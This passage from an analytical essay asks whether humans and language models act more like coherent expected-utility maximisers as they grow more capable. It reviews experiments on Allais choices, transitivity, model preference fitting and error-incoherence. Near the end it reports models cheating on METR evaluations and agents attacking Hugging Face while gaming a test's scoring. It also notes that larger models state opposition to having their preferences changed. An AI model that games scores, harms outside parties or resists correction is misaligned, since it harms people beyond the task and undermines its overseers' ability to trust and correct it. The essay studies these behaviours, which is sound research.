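The first two rows come from one study, in which the prizes and odds stayed the same and only the descriptions of the gambles changed. The three rows on the Dutch public come from another, in which the size of the prizes affected the results far more than whether they were real. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that real payment reduces the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate is not statistically reliable once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article.

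The last row reflects how Allais divided the tickets whose prizes change. Moving from A to B changes 11 tickets, of which 10 get a better prize and one gets nothing. Experimenters who divide the changed tickets more evenly often find the reverse pattern, in which people take the risk in the first question and avoid it in the second.

These results count against prospect theory as a complete account of how people choose, but they give little support to expected utility. The reverse pattern also violates expected utility, and 59% of the people in the last row were inconsistent in one way or the other. Changing the size of the prizes could lead a maximiser to choose B and D instead of A and C, but never A and D. A maximiser who understood both descriptions of the same gamble would choose the same way each time.

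Careless mistakes don't explain the first row either. If people had consistent preferences and were equally likely to make a mistake on either question, choosing A with D would be as common as choosing B with C, but it was more than six times as common.

Expected utility theory predicts people's choices best when the prizes are small. In a student version of the Dutch experiment, 92% of those playing for real money and 95% of those playing for imaginary money made consistent choices. Blavatskyy and colleagues reasonably consider a theory that explains the choices of nine people in ten a great success. But some of that success may be due to easy questions. With a top prize of $28, option A pays $5.60 for certain and option B is worth about $7.80 on average. Most people can afford to lose $5.60, so they have little reason to avoid the risk in either question.

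### Cycles or changes of mind

The Allais pattern violates independence, which takes a fairly special series of trades to exploit. A cycle of preferences is easier to exploit, as the agent that paid pennies to swap fruit showed. People could develop cycles by ignoring small differences. Suppose you choose whichever gamble has the larger prize, unless the chances of winning differ by at least 10 percentage points, in which case you choose the better chance. You can choose between these gambles:

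- P: a 30% chance of £50
- Q: a 36% chance of £45
- R: a 42% chance of £40

You choose P over Q and Q over R, because the chances in each pair are only 6 points apart. But the chances for P and R are 12 points apart, so you choose R over P.

Tversky tested for cyclical preferences in 1969. He showed each participant every pair from a set of five gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. People often gave different answers to the same question, so he counted them as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time. He concluded that some people's preferences were cyclical by that standard.

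Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her choices across the three days combine into a cycle in the same way as the three friends' votes on their holiday.

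They propose a different test. If someone's ranking may change but is transitive at every moment, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Suppose another adviser picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90%, and x over z 70%. His majority choices don't form a cycle, but the left-hand side is 1.1, so he fails. He ranks y above x at most 10% of the time, and z above y at most 10%, so if he were always transitive he would pick x over z at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

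Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to many other sets of human and animal choices. Violations were about as rare as expected by chance, even with some options that researchers had designed to cause cycles.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive, however. A person who preferred x to y, y to z and z to x half the time, and had the opposite cycle the other half, would choose each option 50% of the time in every pair. They would pass, with a left-hand side of only 0.5, although their preferences were never transitive. The test also assumes that people draw at random from a mixture of preferences each time they choose. Birnbaum (2011) notes this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, and contrasts the test with another way of analysing such data.

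Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's experiment. They use a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, as in the rule that ignores small differences in the odds. The model fits most participants well, and many of them violate Tversky's majority standard in ways it predicts. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the student's adviser violates that standard too. But the model, unlike random changes of mind, gives a reason why cycles would appear among these particular gambles.

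Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, people might not have one fixed utility function. Someone whose ranking of the options is transitive every day but changes overnight never has cyclic preferences, yet no single ranking predicts what she will choose next week. The adviser is a special case, because her goal of walking as little as possible is stable, and anyone who knew her timetable could predict her choices. Showing that people are maximisers therefore requires finding a stable goal behind the changes, as well as showing that their preferences are transitive at each moment.

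### Whether successful people are more consistent

If more capable people made more consistent choices, that would support the argument that capable systems become maximisers. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested this with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, each was equally likely to be the one that did, and points in one usually cost more than points in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions and paid €0.25 for each point earned in it.

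The measure of consistency is how much we would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove every contradiction between their choices. Suppose a participant has a budget of 100 in each of two decisions.

- In the first, x costs 1 and y costs 2. She buys 20 points in x and 40 in y.
- In the second, x costs 2 and y costs 1. She buys 40 points in x and 20 in y.

In the first decision, she chose 20 and 40, although 40 and 20 would have cost only 80 and left her enough to add points to both accounts. This shows that she preferred 20 and 40. In the second decision, she chose 40 and 20, although 20 and 40 would have cost only 80. No utility function that values extra points fits both decisions. Shrinking both budgets by 20% removes the contradiction, so her score is 0.80, where 1 means no contradictions.

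The average score was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory study, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 decisions, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch panel, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and people with less education scored 2.6 points lower than those with more. The largest gap, 5.1 points, was between older and younger people.

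Choi and colleagues also compared consistency with wealth in 517 households, using the score of the person most involved in managing each household's money. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics. Estimates ranged from 15% to 19% across different versions of the analysis, and adding the household's income in earlier years made little difference.

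They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but they observed people's consistency without changing it. Some habit they didn't measure, such as being careful with figures, could improve both test scores and savings. Wealthy people may also get more practice at dividing money between investments, in which case wealth would lead to consistency.

Participants could also be consistent in this experiment without maximising expected utility. A participant who always put every point in account x, even when y was much cheaper and just as likely to pay out, would score a perfect 1. When Choi and colleagues also counted failures to favour the cheaper account as inconsistent, the average score fell to 0.733.

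Some of the Allais experiments bear more directly on the argument about exploitation. In one, 70% of 54 professional traders made choices that fitted expected utility, compared with 47% of 30 students. Another tested people before and after they experienced arbitrage, which is trading that profits from inconsistencies. The share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 26% to 48%. In a group whose arbitrage was only "cheap talk", the share rose by about as much, from 33% to 54%, so people may not need to lose real money to become more consistent. A group with no arbitrage averaged 32%.

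This is the kind of pressure toward coherence that Grace describes, and it seems to work on people fairly quickly. But about half of those who had experienced arbitrage were still inconsistent afterwards. The groups were small, and the figures don't show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to other kinds of decision.

### When a simple rule does better

Some inconsistency may be worth having, because thinking takes time and effort. Choi and colleagues point out that people may adopt simple rules when the best choice is hard to work out, and these rules can make their choices inconsistent. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into resource-rational analysis, which compares ways of deciding by weighing the value of the choices they lead to against the time and effort they take.

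Suppose you are looking for a flat, and 30 are available. Each is worth between 0 and 100 to you, with every value equally likely, and each viewing reduces your gain by 2. If you view all 30, the best one is worth about 96.8 on average, but the viewings reduce your gain by 60, to about 36.8. If you instead take the first flat worth at least 80, you need about five viewings. That flat is worth 90 on average, and the viewings reduce your gain by 10, to about 80. In this example, a satisficer gains more than twice as much as someone who insists on finding the best flat.

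The rule that produced a cycle of gambles can be sensible for the same reason. On average, P pays £15, Q pays £16.20 and R pays £16.80. Choosing P over Q loses £1.20 and choosing Q over R loses 60p, but the rule correctly chooses R over P, where the difference is largest, at £1.80. Someone who is rarely offered a cycle of trades might do well to keep the rule.

We could describe a person who follows the best possible rule as maximising expected utility, if we count the time and effort that thinking takes. But finding the best rule also takes time and effort. People get most of their rules from habit, upbringing and evolution, so a rule may be useful in familiar situations and bad in new ones.

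The example also gives a reason to expect machines to differ from people. If each viewing reduced the final value by only 0.02, viewing all 30 flats would leave about 96.2, while taking the first one worth at least 80 would leave 89.9. A thorough comparison is more worthwhile when thinking takes less time and effort, so a machine that thinks quickly has less use for some human shortcuts. It would still need others, because many real problems have far more options than any machine could examine, and because a long search can favour options that the machine has overestimated, as the raffle winner found with her widgets.

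### From people to machines

People are a clear counterexample to the claim that only maximisers can achieve difficult things. People who would fail Allais's test have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. This doesn't refute the weaker claim that goal-seekers become more like maximisers as they become more capable. The results from the Dutch panel, the traders and the people who experienced arbitrage all give that claim some support.

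Human examples can show that something is possible, but not that it will continue far beyond human ability. The differences in ability between people are small compared with those that writers on AI risk have in mind. Consistency might keep rising with ability, or it might level off once the remaining inconsistencies do too little harm to be worth fixing, and the human results fit both possibilities. People also can't inspect and rewrite their own preferences, which was Omohundro's main reason for expecting machines to be different.

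The human evidence weakens Yudkowsky's argument that people can't model a much more capable machine better than by treating it as a coherent agent. Kahneman and Tversky found a better model of human beings by asking simple questions with few options, and they didn't need to be cleverer than the people who answered. Researchers could ask a machine similar questions, but they would learn less if its choices were inconsistent only in situations too complicated for people to check.

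Some people who write about AI prefer not to call humans goal-directed in the sense that a maximiser is. In their view, human behaviour comes from habits like those that Turner expects training to produce, rather than from a search for the best action under one fixed utility function. The two processes can produce similar behaviour in ordinary situations but very different behaviour in extreme ones. For example, someone who loves gardening will water her plants every day, but if she gained enormous power, she probably wouldn't cover the Earth with gardens.

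The effects of framing and description fit this view well, since they show that people's choices depend on context. The Dutch panel fits it less well, because most participants were fairly consistent over 25 decisions, though these were all of one kind. People also make plans that take decades and give up habits that get in the way. A person who decides to become president may organise most of her life around that goal, in contexts that have little in common. Some human goals therefore come to guide behaviour much more widely, even if they begin as habits tied to particular contexts.

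The human example also does not show that systems which don't maximise are safe. People have conquered their neighbours and ruled them by force, and there is no reason to think conquerors answer Allais's questions more consistently than anyone else. People have also driven many species to extinction, often because they wanted food or land, not because they wanted the animals gone. Grace therefore finds humans alarming even though they are some way from being maximisers.

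People have driven some species extinct without following a single long plan. Many people each did a little of the damage over generations, and any one of them could have lost interest without saving the species. The animals couldn't stop them because people were so much more capable. Individuals who try to seize power usually face opponents about as capable as they are, which may largely explain why most attempts fail. A machine far more capable than people would not face that obstacle, even if it were as inconsistent as they are.

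## Whether AI systems act more like maximisers as they improve

People differ too little in ability to show whether more capable agents keep getting more consistent. Language models differ much more, and researchers can ask a small model and a large one the same questions. If the pressure toward coherence is strong, the larger models should look more like maximisers.

### Choices that fit a utility function

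The best-known evidence that AI systems act more like maximisers as they improve comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" for the outcome it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They measured ability by the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

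The fitted function allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. If x is 1 unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Models with higher exam scores came closer to the axioms in several ways:

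- They more often picked the same outcome whichever order the options came in, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness.
- Their preferences contained fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models.
- The fitted utility function predicted more of the answers that the researchers had held back.
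- The utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average for its outcomes. This was also true when a model had to estimate the chances itself, for example of different candidates winning an election.

The tests of completeness and transitivity are easier to pass than they sound. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would pass both, as long as no two descriptions were the same length. A utility function would predict all its answers, even though the program wouldn't care whether any of the outcomes described actually happened.

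The lottery results are harder to explain in this way. In the holiday example, the traveller's choices between lotteries showed how far apart the outcomes were for her. Mazeika and colleagues instead get these distances from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Even a perfect maximiser might give different distances by the two methods, so their closer match in larger models is a real finding. But the match is measured by average error, so a model could come close on average and still make the Allais choices.

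Another test used 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation led to a good or bad ending with set probabilities. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting situations as means to the endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

The result on completeness can be read another way. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and averaging over both orders did make the utility functions fit much better. But a gap in the model's preferences would produce the same answers. To tell a gap from indifference, they would need to improve one option slightly, as Thornley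 did with the pots of dollar bills. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it wouldn't be indifferent between the car and $3,000.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. So the fitted utilities had some influence outside the A-or-B format, but the models often chose something they had ranked lower.

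A simple program trained on a model's internal activity could also predict the model's preferences, and it was more accurate for larger models. This shows that the models contain information about the ranking, but not that they use it to choose.

The content of the models' preferences gives mixed support to the argument for catastrophe. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which counts against a simple link between coherence and power-seeking. They were also more opposed to having their preferences changed. This fits instrumental convergence, since a system that keeps its goals is more likely to achieve them. Both results concern what the models said they preferred, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models actively resist changes to their values.

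### Asking in a different way

If a model has a utility function in any useful sense, it should express the same preferences however it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long passages about software. The models' rankings stayed very similar.

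Larger changes of format had more effect. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models expressed in short answers with those in longer ones and found only a weak correlation. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one set of dollar values fits a model's answers to two kinds of question, and found that it does not. For example, a model that judges that a certain person would value a lamp at $50 and a chair at $80 should also judge that a lamp for $20 is a better deal for her than a chair for $60. These judgements were about somebody else's preferences, though, so they may show that the models predict people badly, not that the models' own values are inconsistent.

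Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about religion might run from a law that tolerates private prayer to one that fully protects public worship. They kept 100 ladders that passed their checks and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As the version improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

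Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. The table shows the pass rate for models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

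Reasoning usually helped, but greater size didn't reliably help. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, though they didn't test this.

When the models compared two versions on the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Suppose a model always chooses version 5 over version 4, but chooses version 4 over some alternative 60% of the time and version 5 over the same alternative only 50% of the time. The test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people adds the first two rates and subtracts the third, and the result must not exceed 1. Here it is 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce those choices, so the failure is more serious than a model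 changing its mind between consistent rankings.

But the pass rate exaggerates how often this happens. Each sequence has six steps and fails if there is even one small dip. If each step had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, about 61% of sequences would pass. Most of the models' preferences rose with the ladder, and a version's position helped predict choices the researchers had held back.

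The test can also overstate coherence. A model that never chose anything on the ladder would pass every time, because its choices would never change. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices also changed unusually little from one version to the next, so some of its apparent coherence may be indifference to the feature that varied. The study is good evidence that a well-fitting utility function can hide local contradictions, but weaker evidence about which models are the most coherent.

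A fitted utility function may also be weak evidence of what motivates a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. A model with 9 billion parameters did about as well as the others, at 93.6%. They then tried to use these preferences to get better work from the models, but found no reliable effect.

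### Choices with consequences

A model faces no consequences for misstating which task it prefers, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models chose between two questions to answer in one experiment and between tasks from real occupations in another. The researchers stopped the work on these longer tasks early to save money, without telling the models beforehand.

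For the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and the frequency of cycles. Some of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which can create cycles. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. Ranking the remaining models by ability instead of using their scores gave −0.43, which could be due to chance. For the occupational tasks, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25.

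Wang and colleagues think the full results are more representative, because a model with a strong position bias is inconsistent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for judging whether somebody could exploit the model, but less so for judging whether its goals are becoming more coherent, because a model could lose the habit of picking the first option without acquiring any new goal. Mazeika and colleagues' account also implies that such a habit may express only indifference between the options.

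The experiments did find preferences that were stable and surprising. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The models also preferred abstract questions to nearly every kind of question that real people had asked. These abstract questions were written to match what models produce when free to write anything. Developers presumably didn't intend to train either preference, which fits Turner's view that a trained system doesn't necessarily want what its trainers reward.

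Neither preference suggests a single overriding goal. In sessions where the models had free time and some software tools, the more capable ones did more, but they also covered more topics. A system becoming a maximiser of one simple thing might be expected to narrow its activities, though ten-turn sessions are too short to show much.

A proper test of whether a model maximises expected utility requires knowing what the model believes as well as what it chooses. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to four models. They asked each model how likely the patient was to have a disease and, separately, asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out which utilities for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral best explained the decisions.

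Suppose the loss is 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed disease and 0.6 for deferring. If p is the probability of disease, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. A maximiser would rule out the disease when p is below 15%, defer between 15% and 40%, and diagnose it above 40%. The following table shows how often each model's decisions matched the rule implied by its own estimated losses.

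| Model | Ordinary question | Question includes the model's own estimate of p | Question includes the true p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning looks like a perfect maximiser in the middle column. But including a probability in the question also changed the utilities that explained the decisions, so each column may fit a different utility function. In expected utility theory, beliefs and values are separate. Hearing that it will probably rain should make you more likely to take an umbrella, but it shouldn't change how much you dislike getting wet.

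The first column also needs careful interpretation, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and any agent that always defers fits a cost function in which deferring has almost no cost. The models' general descriptions of their own costs were also inaccurate, matching between 24% and 58% of their decisions.

These studies support a limited version of the coherence claim. More capable models often make choices that a utility function can summarise, at least within one kind of question. There is much weaker evidence that the same function applies to other kinds of question, or that it governs what the models do.

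### Failing in the same way each time

Instead of testing preferences, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined mistakes. They wanted to know whether a model that fails a task fails in the same way each time. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value near 0 means the model keeps making the same mistake, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, and a value near 1 means its mistakes are nearly random.

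They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, the random share was still larger in the long attempts, though both were about equally accurate.

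The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they had learned the target before they learned to pursue it consistently.

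Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One published objection is that the paper overstates its case. Its own results give this some support, because the finding about longer reasoning is consistent across experiments but the finding about model size is not.

A rise in error-incoherence also needn't mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose a small model overestimates a distance by 3 km on average, with a variance of 1. Its error is 3² + 1 = 10, and 10% of that comes from variance. A larger model overestimates it by only 1 km, with the same variance. Its error is 1² + 1 = 2, and 50% of that comes from variance. The larger model is more accurate and no more erratic, but its error-incoherence is five times as high.

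The choice of tasks matters even more. Most of them had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for them. If the objective were badly specified, they would expect the systematic part of the error to dominate as models improved. The arguments from Goodhart's law are about badly specified objectives. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured, for example, come from training a model successfully on a flawed score. The results from these tasks therefore give some reason to worry less about goals that nobody trained, but little reason to worry less about proxies. Hägele and colleagues make a similar point when they call for more research on misspecified goals.

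Error-incoherence is also different from violating the axioms. An agent that is indifferent between two routes and tosses a coin each time has high variance, but its preferences may satisfy all four axioms. The agent that paid pennies to swap apples, quinces and pears had preferences that formed a cycle, but it might make the same swaps every time. If the right answer was to keep the money, its error would then be entirely systematic, so its error-incoherence would be zero.

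The paper also includes a survey that uses "coherence" in another sense. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Many people would probably call a thermostat more coherent than a large company, because it has one simple aim and its parts rarely work against each other. But the company can combine thousands of people's work into a plan that takes years. As systems become more capable, the thermostat's kind of coherence may well fall while the ability to carry out long plans rises. That ability matters more for the argument about catastrophe, and AI companies are working hard to increase it.

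### Using the abilities they have

A model that often fails to reach a goal may lack the ability, or may have the ability and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate these explanations. It defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a goal, and measures this by comparing how well the model does on a task that combines several abilities with how well it could do if it used them fully.

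Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an assistant finds the cheapest flight 90% of the time when that is all it has to do, and fills in a booking form correctly 90% of the time. If it used both abilities fully, and the two kinds of mistake were independent, it would book the cheapest flight 81% of the time. If it actually does so 54% of the time, it achieves two thirds of what it could.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. In Grace's terms, the models passed up opportunities they could have taken. Their measure of goal-directedness is useful for this dispute because it can stay the same while a model's abilities improve. But the result is from 2025 and concerns goals the researchers assigned, so it can't show whether later models have become more persistent, or whether any of them has goals of its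 own.

A related study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested an agent's basic abilities before changing its environment in controlled ways. The agent was clearly goal-directed. It coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But its behaviour was also affected by irrelevant features that looked like goals, which a consistent maximiser that understood the task would have ignored.

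### Cheating and the attack on Hugging Face

Behaviour observed outside these experiments looks more worrying. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model's result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

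Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if METR leaves out the 20 tasks. Cheating makes the model's competence hard to judge, because a system that looks for ways round a task may never show whether it could have done the task properly.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR judged that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

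Both cases look like examples of Goodhart's law. The developers used a score as a proxy for ability, and the systems acted in ways that made the score a worse measure of ability or harmed people outside the test. The attack also doesn't look like the random error that Hägele and colleagues describe, since hundreds of agents took part. But the agents were in contact with each other, so they aren't hundreds of independent cases.

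Neither case shows that the systems have a single utility function. An agent with one fixed goal, such as a high score in every test it ever takes, might have behaved like this, but so might an agent that had learned to investigate the scoring whenever it faced a test, but not in other situations. The robot that learned to think about what its trainer would reward illustrates how training could produce that habit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the agents would do after the test, or when a higher score in one task meant a lower score in the next.

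The attack does bear on how much maximisation is needed for harm. The agents harmed an outside company just by pursuing a proxy hard within one task. An account of AI risk that applies only to perfectly consistent maximisers would have given no reason to expect this.

### Separating coherence from competence

A model that improves makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so its choices will become more consistent even if its goals stay the same. For example, it may stop choosing a bad gamble only because it no longer misreads 1% as 10%. Researchers could allow for this by asking a model to state the prizes and chances in an Allais question before it chooses, and counting only the cases in which it states them correctly. If larger models are more consistent only because they misread fewer questions, they should be no more consistent than smaller models in these cases.

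Researchers could also fit a utility function to one kind of choice and use it to predict another, such as which jobs a model will do carefully. The prediction would need to beat simple rules, like picking the first option or the one with the longer description. If its advantage over these rules grew as models became more capable, that would be better evidence of a stable goal than a close fit within a single questionnaire.

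Mistakes would be more informative if the researchers chose the wrong goal themselves. They could train models of several sizes on a score that left out something people wanted, as the designers of the farming system left out the wetland, and then test them on unfamiliar tasks. Greater competence would reduce the random errors. More coherent pursuit of the score would push the remaining errors in the same direction, even across tasks that had little else in common. The researchers should report bias and variance separately, since the ratio can rise just because the bias has fallen.

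The most direct test would count the opportunities that a system passes up. Researchers could offer an agent extra computing time, a useful tool or a chance to keep working after its deadline, in a setting where none of these could do harm. They would first check that the agent could use each one and knew it would help, and then vary what the agent had to give up to take it. A system that was becoming a maximiser would take more and more of the opportunities that were worth the trade, including small and unfamiliar ones. If larger models passed up as many of these as smaller ones did, they would be getting better at their tasks without moving along Grace's spectrum towards maximising.
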